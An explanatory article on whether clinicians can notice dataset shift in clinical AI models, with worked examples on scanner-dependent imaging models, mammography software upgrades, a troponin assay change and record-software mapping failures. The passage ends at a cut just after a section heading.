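# Can clinicians detect dataset shift in clinical AI models?

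## The argument and the kinds of shift it covers

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. For example, a family doctor can enter a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits into a heart-risk calculator, which returns the patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. If the chance is 20% or more, a traditional threshold, the doctor classes the patient as high-risk and considers treatment. In hospitals, the software usually collects the inputs itself from the electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores patients' data, and alerts a doctor or nurse on screen when the probability passes a set threshold. Because staff don't have to type in the inputs, they have little reason to look at them.

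Developers build such a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) includes among these models both a traditional regression on clinical and laboratory measurements and a deep-learning model that predicts atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from electrocardiograms recorded while the rhythm is normal. Both kinds of model summarize how findings were related to outcomes in past patients, and they stay useful only as long as that relationship is roughly the same in current patients.

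Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was developed on and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives doctors and nurses at the bedside a role in noticing such mismatches, alongside hospitals' technical staff. Whether clinicians can do this depends on what they can observe, which varies a good deal between kinds of shift.

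### Right and wrong predictions

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients above the threshold who turn out to have the condition. For an alert, it is the share of alerts that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model placed above the threshold. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have or develop the condition.

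A calibration fault can matter a lot and still be hard to see, as a comparison of two British heart-risk calculators shows. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham in two million patients. The two calculators ranked patients almost equally well. Given one patient who went on to develop disease and one who did not, each assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed it about 77 times in 100. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. A doctor using NICE Framingham would have had little chance of noticing this in the office, because patients come one at a time and the outcome may be ten years away.

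A wrong prediction also doesn't mean that something has gone wrong with the model or its data. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and experts often recommend advanced surgery from a probability of 10% upward. Van Calster and colleagues explain that using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. A surgeon who finds three benign tumors in a row among patients scored just above 10% learns almost nothing about whether the model is working, because this would happen nearly three times in four even with a perfectly calibrated model. A change in the rate of false alarms would be informative, but it is hard for one clinician to detect from their own cases.

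### Three kinds of shift

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how common each combination of findings and outcome is. If P₀ stands for the patients whose data the developers used and P₁ for the patients the model serves now, then dataset shift, as Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, define it, is simply

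P₀(X, Y) ≠ P₁(X, Y).

The joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y).

The bar means "given". P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome given the findings, and P(X|Y) is how the findings are distributed given whether a patient has the condition. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation of inputs to outcome stays the same (P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), but P₀(Y|X) = P₁(Y|X)). Suppose a practice full of students takes over the patients of a retiring colleague in an older part of town. It now has many more 70-year-old smokers. Each has the same risk as before, so the heart calculator can remain accurate for them, but the number of people above 20% rises immediately. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*,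 which reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK's medicines regulator, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) note that, with treatment thresholds in general, the number of people treated can change substantially while the model needs no refitting. The shift causes harm when the model already performed poorly on the kinds of patients who have become common. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model fitted to limited data tends toward simple rules that work for the kinds of patients who were plentiful in that data and may fail for others.

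In prevalence shift, the condition becomes more or less common while its appearance stays the same, so P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y) but P₀(X|Y) = P₁(X|Y). For example, suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and raises a false alert for 10% of patients without the condition. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the model would flag 80 of them and 90 of the others, for a PPV of 80/170, or 47%. If only 20 in 1,000 had it, the model would flag 16 of them and 98 of the others, and the PPV would drop to 14%, although sensitivity would still be 80%. A nurse who used to find almost half of the alerts justified would now find one in seven justified, and might well notice the change.

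If prevalence rises instead, to 300 sick patients in 1,000, the PPV rises to 77%, and the model would seem to have improved to the people who receive the alerts. But the number of sick patients it misses would triple, from 20 to 60.

In concept shift, the risk associated with the same inputs changes: P₀(Y|X) ≠ P₁(Y|X). Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern on chest X-rays. Certain forms of it that indicated bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might have indicated COVID-19 afterward.

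Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), because a finding that once indicated a 50% risk indicates a lower risk when the disease becomes rarer. But it changes every patient's odds of having the condition by the same factor, so a single adjustment to the model's output corrects for it. In the invented example, the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies the odds by 9/49, which turns a 50% risk into one of about 16%. Concept shift can't be corrected this way, because some findings may have changed in how they relate to the disease while others have not.

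Real changes usually involve more than one kind of shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of younger men. Clinics then use it with conventional 1.5-tesla machines on men of other ages. The images differ in quality, the prostates differ in size and appearance, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. Castro and colleagues call the change caused by the scanner acquisition shift, because the anatomy is the same and only its measurement differs. Dombrowski and colleagues classify it as covariate shift. This kind of shift may be hard for clinicians to notice because the patients look the same as before.

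The right repair depends on the kind of shift. Recalibrating a model's outputs can correct a prevalence shift, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that it may drastically worsen calibration if the true cause is a covariate shift. A drop in performance does not show which kind of shift caused it, so Rotalinti and colleagues propose first establishing whether performance has deteriorated, then looking for changes in patients or measurements, and then reviewing how people label and define the condition. They expect this to require clinicians, data scientists and regulatory specialists working together. A clinician's remark that the alerts seem off could prompt such an investigation, but would probably not be enough to identify the kind of shift.

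### The argument of the 2021 letter

Finlayson and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which dataset shift occurs only when the mismatch makes a machine-learning system underperform. The wider definition, which also covers harmless mismatches, is more convenient for asking what people can detect, because a clinician can correctly notice that the patients have changed even if the model performs as well as before.

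The letter consists of a few paragraphs and a long table. Finlayson and colleagues start from the observation that the clinicians who use an AI system are generally responsible for identifying and reporting its emerging problems, and they ask whether clinicians are adequately prepared to do so. They do not number the steps of their reasoning, but the steps are easy enough to recover:

1. Clinical models malfunction when technology, patients or behavior change, and many of these changes are subtle.
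2. Clinicians see the patients and know their own practice, so they can notice when either is atypical or has recently changed.
3. Clinicians form their own judgment about each patient, so they can notice when a model's prediction is out of line with it.
4. If reporting is easy and somebody acts on the reports, what clinicians notice will reach people who can correct the model or switch it off.

Conclusion: recognizing and mitigating dataset shift takes vigilant clinicians as well as sound technical oversight.

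The claim that models malfunction in this way is well supported. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues cite published studies for the causes they list, and most of these report a drop in model performance or a change in inputs when conditions changed. The claims about clinicians have no comparable support. Finlayson and colleagues did not test clinicians or count reports. Their one detailed case of a model in live use is a sepsis alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020, and they do not say who first noticed the problem. Clinicians who are well placed to notice a shift could still miss it, and comparing a model's output with their own judgment works only if that judgment is sound and the output has not already swayed it.

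The point about reporting describes what hospitals should do more than what they do now. Finlayson and colleagues write that governance teams must make it easy to raise a concern, and must tell the clinician that they have noted it and what, if anything, they have done.

Finlayson and colleagues call for both vigilance and oversight. They do not claim that vigilant clinicians would catch most shifts, or any particular share of them, and they leave their question about preparedness open. Others have since presented vigilance simply as a duty. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, retells the sepsis case and adds that clinicians will need to stay vigilant and report discrepancies between their judgment and the AI's predictions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) returns to preparedness, saying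 that hospitals and schools seldom require or test the skills a clinician would need to evaluate a model independently. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, however, emerging regulatory guidance puts primary responsibility for monitoring a model after its release on the manufacturer or software provider.

### Who watches for what

The letter's table contains 14 questions about what may have changed, three on technology, six on population and setting, and five on behavior. Under each, Finlayson and colleagues assign tasks to two parties. The governance committee is the hospital group that approves, monitors and can switch off clinical models. Front-line clinicians are the doctors, nurses and other professionals who see a model's output while caring for patients. In condensed form:

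| What may have changed | Governance committee | Front-line clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: scanners, assays, other devices | Compare devices with those the model expects; track changes | Flag changes in data-acquisition protocols |
| Technology: IT practices, such as code sets | Have routine IT procedures flag institution-wide changes | Flag changes that IT may miss, such as new documentation templates |
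| Technology: record software | Check variable mappings before launch; monitor inputs and outputs after | Flag mapping errors, and models that behave differently after an update |
| Population: demographics | Monitor patient characteristics; find groups with poorer accuracy | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Setting: a new kind of clinic or ward | Consider running the model silently first | Flag outputs that seem less sensible there |
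| Population: treatments, standard of care | Monitor accuracy and calibration | Flag systematic over- or underprediction |
| Population: disease incidence | Monitor diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Flag over- or underprediction in particular groups |
| Population: season | Look for seasonal patterns in performance | Flag over- or underprediction in particular seasons |
| Population: new diseases, unexpected events | Monitor performance; keep channels open for reports | Flag models that recent events may affect |
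| Behavior: incentives, such as payment rules | Monitor accuracy; ask about coming changes in coding | Flag models that depend on diagnostic codes |
| Behavior: patients' habits | Review the model's assumptions about behavior | Flag models that new trends may affect |
| Behavior: clinical practice | Work with hospital leaders to flag major changes | Flag subtle changes that may matter to models |
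| Behavior: names and definitions of diseases | Recheck performance when criteria change | Flag models for reassessment |
| Behavior: reliance on the AI itself | Educate users; monitor over- and underreliance | Know the intended use; watch for one's own biases |

The paper assigns measurement and institution-wide change mostly to the committee, and local or subtle changes to clinicians. The row on IT practices gives the example of the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, successive revisions of the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use to code diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues want routine IT procedures to flag a change of that size, and they ask clinicians only to notice changes in IT and documentation practices that the IT department may miss. The row does not imply that a doctor would infer a new code set from the odd behavior of a risk score.

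### What there is to detect

A clinician who "notices dataset shift" may have noticed any of several things. The easiest to describe is an upstream change, which is a change in whatever produces the model's inputs, such as a new scanner, a new assay, a redesigned form, or an unfamiliar group of patients. A clinician can notice this without knowing anything about the model.

A person can notice that a model's output has changed, with more frequent alerts or higher scores than last month, without knowing the cause. There may be no fault behind the change, as with the practice that acquired many elderly smokers. The inputs can also change with little sign of it in the output. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the mix of scanners behind a set of mammograms and ran statistical tests to see which would detect the change. With 250 examinations, a test that compared the model's outputs caught 25%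 of the scanner shifts. Tests that compared features of the images caught at least 80%, except for one that used an untrained network. The output test did better on changes in prevalence. These were automatic tests, and we can't tell from the figures whether the model's accuracy suffered. Still, a person who sees only the scores, one patient at a time, has less information than the output test had.

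A model can also lose accuracy, meaning that its predictions agree less well with what happens to patients. Detecting this requires patient outcomes, which Dombrowski and colleagues observe that hospitals often lack when checking a model in use. Clinicians do learn some outcomes, and they can recognize a false alert when the patient turns out to be well, but when an alert should have appeared and did not, there is nothing on the screen for them to question. A fall in PPV is therefore much easier to notice at the bedside than a fall in sensitivity. Worsening calibration is even harder to notice. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, far more than most clinicians could follow up and remember.

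Sorted this way, eight of the 14 rows in the clinicians' column of the letter's table are about noticing a change in the world around the model, or working out which models such a change might affect. Only four are about judging the predictions, either as less sensible in a new setting or as systematically too high or too low. The row on record software involves some of each, and the row on reliance is about clinicians monitoring their own behavior.

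Noticing a change in the world is probably often the more feasible job. Radiographers know about a new scanner, and nurses know about a new form they fill in every day. But five of the rows, from unexpected events down to new disease definitions, also require the clinician to judge which models a change might affect, which means knowing what the models use. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues describe how an order set, a bundle of tests that staff request together as routine, can artificially inflate patients' risk scores if a model treats the ordering of one of those tests as a sign of illness. The physicians who introduce the order set know about it, but unless someone has told them what the risk score is based on, they have no reason to connect it to the score or report anything.

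## New scanners, imaging practices and laboratory assays

A physician who introduces an order set could ask whether a risk score uses one of its tests. There may be nobody who can answer the equivalent question about an imaging model, because its input is a grid of pixel values and even the developers often don't know which features of the pixels its predictions depend on. Some of those features come from the machine that took the image.

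### How a model comes to depend on a scanner

Two X-ray machines produce slightly different images of the same hip. Their detectors differ in resolution and noise, their software adjusts contrast differently, and their radiographers choose different settings. Together, these differences can allow a model to tell the machines apart even when a person can't.

The trace can do harm because it is related to disease. Hospitals don't assign patients to X-ray machines at random. Someone who has fallen and cannot stand is X-rayed in the emergency department, while someone whose hip has ached for months is X-rayed on a different machine at an outpatient clinic. Suppose each machine images 1,000 people, and 120 of the emergency patients have a broken hip, compared with 10 of the outpatients. A program that used only the machine's identity could give every emergency patient a risk of 12% and every outpatient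 a risk of 1%, and it would be perfectly calibrated. If it compared a random patient with a fracture to a random patient without one, it would give the patient with the fracture the higher risk 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this proportion the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on past images, and a machine's trace can reduce errors just as a visible fracture line can. A real model may well use both. Write A for the anatomy in the image and S for the machine's trace. If the two are independent once we know whether the hip is broken, the best prediction from the training data is

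odds of fracture = overall odds × P(A|fracture)/P(A|no fracture) × P(S|fracture)/P(S|no fracture).

In the example, the last factor is about 2 for the emergency machine and about 1/7 for the outpatient one. If the hospital replaces the emergency machine with another of the outpatient type, every image will carry the same trace. The trace will then give no information about fractures, so the correct factor will be 1, but the model will still multiply everyone's odds by 1/7. A patient whose risk should be 50% based on the X-ray will get a prediction of about 13%.

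This is a concept shift, because the same pixels now correspond to a different risk. If the new machine were of a type absent from the training data, the images would be unfamiliar to the model. That would be closer to covariate shift, and it would be hard to predict whether the scores would rise or fall.

Dombrowski and colleagues call this kind of dependence shortcut learning, and say a model may rely on an irrelevant feature even when clinically relevant features predict the disease better. They give the example of models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model could easily miss untreated patients.

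### Hip fractures in New York

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how far a model can depend on such traces. Some of the team had already found that models for detecting pneumonia could recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, taken from 2008 to 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. About 3% showed a fracture. They ran each image through a neural network trained on everyday photographs, then trained simple models on the network's output to predict 20 things: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 facts about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the date and the urgency of the order.

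The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. They told the two most common scanners apart perfectly (AUC 1.00), and detected whether the order was a priority (0.79) about as well as the fracture (0.78). Facts about the hospital's handling predicted fracture better (0.89) than the X-ray did, and adding the X-ray did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues retested the fracture model on selected patients to find out what information it was using. They kept all 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and chose a similar number without fractures, making the two groups more and more alike. The table combines their AUCs with percentages calculated from the patient counts in their 2018 preprint.

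| How the unfractured group resembled the fractured one | AUC | Fractures flagged | Unfractured hips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

By the last row, the model did no better than guessing. It still flagged three-quarters of the fractures, but it also flagged most of the patients without fractures who had come through the hospital in the same way.

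Finlayson and colleagues reasonably infer from this study that a sudden change of scanner could make such a model malfunction, but the experiment did not include a change of scanner. Its last step matched patients on the scanner and several other variables at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the scanner. The model was also poorly suited to detecting fractures. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized it in ten numbers, eight of which were more closely related to the scanner than to any other recorded variable. They had only 572 X-rays with fractures to train the model on.

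A model from Adelaide, Australia, did much better. Its developers trained it on twice as many images, all from emergency patients, and used one network to crop each X-ray to the hip joint before a second processed it at much higher resolution. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on this model and found an AUC of 0.99 with both random and matched patients, although they had fewer variables to match on. So developers can probably reduce a model's dependence on the scanner. Cropping may help because some of the traces lie at the edge of the image, outside the patient's body.

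Researchers needed access to the scanner records to discover the New York model's dependence. The model was mediocre on an ordinary test set, but nothing suggested that it was detecting anything other than fractures. A radiologist using it would have had little reason to be suspicious until the scanners changed or patients began reaching them in a different way.

Even before any change, the radiologist would have struggled to know how much weight to give the score. If the score already partly reflects signs of the patient's age in the image, a radiologist who then adjusts for age counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together but above the 0.79 achieved with the patient facts alone.

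### Ink on the skin

Some imaging practices leave visible traces. For example, doctors may mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, before photographing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink.

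The network wrongly classified 17 of the 107 moles as melanoma when they were unmarked and 58 when they were marked with ink. When the researchers cropped the marked images to leave only the lesion, the number fell to 3. Because the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the result, so this is better evidence of cause than the hip study. The network detected all 23 melanomas in the marked images and 22 in the unmarked ones, so the ink did harm only by causing false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was especially common in the training images of melanomas.

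The doctor who draws the mark has little reason to think it matters, since a person looking at the mole ignores the ink. A clinic that began marking every mole before photographing it might have noticed that more of the flagged moles were benign, but connecting this with the pen would have taken some luck or an experiment like this one. Finlayson and colleagues point out that dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark lesions at different rates, so the same network could perform quite differently for each group. Once doctors know the cause, they can easily fix the problem by not marking the skin in images meant for a network, as Winkler and colleagues advise.

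Developers can also train a model to rely less on a known artifact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) compared an ordinary melanoma classifier with versions trained to disregard ink or rulers. All of them did almost perfectly on easy images without artifacts and worse when artifacts were present, but the specially trained versions' performance dropped less. This training requires labels showing which images contain the artifact, so it works only for artifacts that somebody has already thought of. The researchers found many of the ink marks with a script that searched by color, and the rest by eye. The script failed on rulers, probably because their pixel values resemble those of hairs, so the researchers labeled every image for rulers by hand.

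### Breast screening: one upgrade and three machines

These models are now several years old. More recent evidence comes mainly from mammography, where researchers have tested commercial products on images from entire screening programs.

The screening service in Grampian, in northeast Scotland, used five mammography units of the same make and model. Four of them received a software upgrade at different times between 2016 and 2019. Researchers later ran a commercial cancer-detection program called Mia on the stored mammograms. With the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, while the service itself had recalled 5%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the vendor calculated a new threshold for the site. With the new threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it, although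 Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% over the same period, and that reader's accuracy did not decline.

The researchers initially knew of no differences between the units. They noticed abrupt steps in the recall rate, then checked the image headers (the technical data that accompany each image) and found that the steps coincided with the upgrade. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 13% of the women and caught 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 caught by the first reader.

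The researchers ran Mia only afterward, so no radiologist had a chance to notice any of this. In live use, readers would probably have noticed the number of flagged mammograms in a session of 50 rise from about 5 to about 15, but they could not have told the cause from the flags. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. In January 2025, Cai, Golatta and colleagues wrote in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* that the effect of such updates on AI models was still unclear.

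In Switzerland, the scores were too low instead of too high on Philips mammography machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 screening examinations from 2022 and 2023. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and differences in the women's age, breast density and medical history did not explain the gap. Among women whose cancers the radiologists had found, the median was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

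With a single threshold of 23, the program would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 would have reduced the misses to 8. These numbers are small, but the Philips images were evidently good enough for people to read, since two radiologists reading each mammogram without AI had caught 33 of the 35 cancers that came to light within a year.

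According to Blum and colleagues, the screening program and its radiologists did not initially know that the AI's scores differed between machines, although the AI was licensed for all of them. The researchers found this out by comparing the scores from each machine. They suspect that the training data contained too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, which makes the AI, told them that most of the images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company had published no detailed breakdown, so a radiographer could not have looked up whether the AI suited the Philips machine.

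This fault would be much harder to notice in daily use than the Scottish one, because a low score is reassuring. The 12 missed cancers were spread over 5,764 examinations, or one in 480, and a radiologist would recognize a miss only after finding the cancer unaided. Blum and colleagues worry that low scores could instead lead radiologists to dismiss suspicious findings. At another site, the machine was incompatible with the program until September 2023, a fault that staff could hardly overlook.

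### Who can see the change

Radiologists can't tell whether an image suits a model by how good it looks. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (Lotter et al., 2025) compared radiologists with an ensemble of research models on 28,278 mammograms. The ensemble's specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared, fell by 4.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. Stronger breast compression slightly lowered the radiologists' specificity but not the ensemble's.

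AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes a smaller experiment in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues added blur, noise and contrast faults to 80 mammograms, at one level that radiologists still found acceptable and another that they did not. Thirteen radiologists and two commercial AI systems then read the images. Verboom presented the results at a European radiology congress in 2025, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the AI systems' performance fell more than the radiologists' as image quality declined.

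Radiographers know when a machine is new and which settings they use, but they may never see the model's output, in which case they have little reason to link it to the equipment. Medical physicists test the machines, but a machine can pass those tests and still disrupt a model's performance, as in Scotland, where all the units met the national quality standards for breast screening. The doctor who reads the images sees the model's scores, but often reads images from several sites and machines and may not hear about a software upgrade at one of them.

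So the people who know about a change are often not the ones who see its effects, and the difference in the pixels may be invisible to all of them. But the image header usually identifies the machine, and in Scotland it also showed the software version. A computer can check this for every image, so nobody has to remember to report it. The letter's main safeguard is a committee that compares the machines in use with those the model is meant for. For planned equipment changes, this therefore seems more dependable than a doctor's vigilance. Radiographers' reports are more useful for changes that no committee planned, such as a new way of positioning patients or marking skin.

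### A new troponin test

Clinicians have a better chance of detecting dataset shift when it comes from a new laboratory test. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and doctors measure it when they suspect a heart attack. Finlayson and colleagues explain that older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, while the newer high-sensitivity tests can also be positive in various other conditions.

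Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients are having a heart attack. The old test detects troponin in 45 of them and in 19 of the other patients, so a patient with detectable troponin has a 70% chance of a heart attack. The new test detects it in all 50, but also in 200 of the others, so the chance falls to 20%. A model trained on the old results would keep treating detectable troponin as a 70% risk until somebody retrained or adjusted it. This is concept shift, caused by the new test and not by any change in the patients.

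Unlike a difference in pixels, a switch to a new troponin test is an identifiable event with a known date. The laboratory can tell the doctors, who have to learn what the new results mean to treat patients. A cardiologist who has learned this, and who knows that a model uses troponin, could predict before the first false alert that the model will overestimate risk. If the alerts do become too frequent, the doctor can see that a patient has detectable troponin in the chart but is plainly not having a heart attack.

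Doctors can still miss this kind of shift. Finlayson and colleagues base the example on a review of the difficulties doctors had with the new tests, and a doctor who still reads a detectable result in the old way will agree with the model's mistake. When troponin is one of dozens of inputs to a general risk score, the doctor who understands the new test best may not know that the score uses it. Finlayson and colleagues cite no clinical model that failed because of the switch, and no doctor who caught such a failure.

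## Record-software updates and the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10

An update to the record software can disrupt a model even when the patients, tests and results stay the same. The chart may still look fine to the doctor, because a model usually gets its data by a different route than the doctor's screen does.

### From the bedside to the model's input

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the laboratory's analyzer measures 5 mmol/L, the laboratory's computer sends the EHR a message with the number, the unit and a code for the test. The EHR stores the result in a field with its own internal code, such as 40817.

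From there the value goes to both the chart and the model. The chart looks up the field's name and shows the doctor a lactate of 5.0 mmol/L. A separate program, written when the hospital installed the model, searches for code 40817, converts the value to the unit the model uses and passes it on.

If a vendor's update changes the code for a result, the chart still displays the result correctly, but the model's program keeps searching under the old code and finds nothing. Finlayson and colleagues warn in their supplement that even routine updates can change the internal definitions of variables and so lead to incorrect predictions. Hand-written rules can also fail this way. An alert about the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after a hospital changed the drug's internal code.

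A missing value usually doesn't stop the program. Doctors order a lactate test only when they have a reason to, so many patients have no recent result, and developers have to decide what the model should do without one. They often fill in a typical value.

An invented model shows what can follow. It estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate from lactate alone:

log-odds of risk = −3 + 0.6 × lactate in mmol/L.

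The log-odds L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The software alerts a nurse when the probability is above 30%, which requires a lactate of about 3.6 mmol/L. Suppose one update leaves the lactate field empty, so the program fills in 1.5, a normal value, and another changes the unit to mg/dL, which makes the number nine times as large for the same amount of lactate.

| Patient | Result in the chart | Number the model receives | Risk score | Alert |
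|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, before the update | 5 mmol/L | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| Sick, field now empty | 5 mmol/L | 1.5 | 11% | No |
| Healthy, before the update | 1.5 mmol/L | 1.5 | 11% | No |
| Healthy, unit now mg/dL | 13.5 mg/dL | 13.5 | 99% | Yes |

Staff would notice the change of unit within hours, because almost every patient with a lactate result would trigger an alert. Even a very low lactate of 0.5 mmol/L would reach the model as 4.5 and score 43%. Any doctor who opened the chart would see a normal lactate beside a risk of 99%, and could report the fault without knowing anything about units.

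The empty field is much harder to notice, because the sick patient gets a plausible score of 11%, the same as a healthy patient's, and no error message appears. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a software library for finding dataset shift, uses the term "silent failures" for cases like this, where a system keeps making predictions without a warning after its data have changed. A doctor who reads the lactate of 5 in the chart will probably realize that the patient is sick, but has no particular reason to wonder why there was no alert.

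If lactate were the only input, the alerts would stop, and nurses used to getting several a week would eventually ask why. Real models often have dozens of inputs, and a fault may affect only some patients, such as those whose blood went to one of two analyzers. Suppose the fault halves a ward's alerts from an average of four a week to two. If alerts arrive independently, a ward that averages four gets two or fewer in about one week in four by chance, so a low week gives the nurses little evidence of a fault. Across ten such wards, the total would fall from 40 to 20. Chance alone would produce a total that low less than once in a thousand weeks, so someone who saw the hospital's total could be almost certain of a change after one week.

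Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to flag errors in variable mappings, the links between a record's fields and a model's inputs. Clinicians can't see these links, only their effects. They would be more likely to catch an error if the screen showed the model's inputs next to its score. A doctor who had just read a lactate of 5 in the chart could then notice that the model was using 1.5.

### A new record system in Boston

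In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive care record system from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system stored measurements in new database tables under new names and numbers. For example, heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) uses this change to test how well prediction models perform after a switch to a new record system. The researchers trained models on data from 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours, whether the patient would die in the unit. The inputs were a few demographic facts and hourly values for 181 vital signs and laboratory tests. More than 90% of the hourly entries were empty because staff measure most of these only occasionally. The researchers filled the gaps with the last measured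 value and also gave the models the time since that measurement.

For each year from 2003 on, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients, as if a hospital retrained its model annually. They did this once with every item number as a separate input, and once after experts sorted the 181 items into 68 groups by clinical meaning. The table gives the largest drop in AUC between the first test year and any later one.

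| Type of model | Separate item numbers | Items grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest's drop of 0.29 is more than half the difference between a perfect model's score and that of guessing. Nestor and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of record system.

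Even with annual retraining on the full history, most of the models that used separate item numbers recovered slowly, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of data from the new system. The delay was probably because the years of records under the old numbers still dominated the training data.

The experts' groups worked better because they put both heart-rate numbers into one input. They also combined measurements of the same quantity, such as glucose from a finger stick, serum and whole blood, after converting them to a common unit. An automatic method that matched items by their written descriptions helped some of the models but not the random forest or the LSTM. So people with clinical knowledge helped prevent the fault here, although nobody had asked them to notice it. However, experts would have to make new groups for every other record system.

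The nurses and doctors in Boston knew about the new software because they used it every day. But the researchers ran their models years later on stored records, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the scores going wrong. It may also exaggerate the danger of replacing a whole record system. A hospital that did this while clinicians were using a model would have to reconnect the model to the new database, and somebody would probably discover then that it was receiving no heart rates. After a routine update that renumbers three fields out of thousands, nobody would have the same reason to check.

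The size of the drop may also be unusual. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies of ways to keep clinical models accurate as data change over time. All 11 that examined calibration reported that it had worsened. Of the 12 that examined how well models ranked patients, only three reported a clear decline, and all three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess. Guo and colleagues also found that having clinical experts group the inputs was the only processing method that preserved the ranking, but the evidence comes from two studies of this one hospital's change of system.

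### A kidney test with a new code

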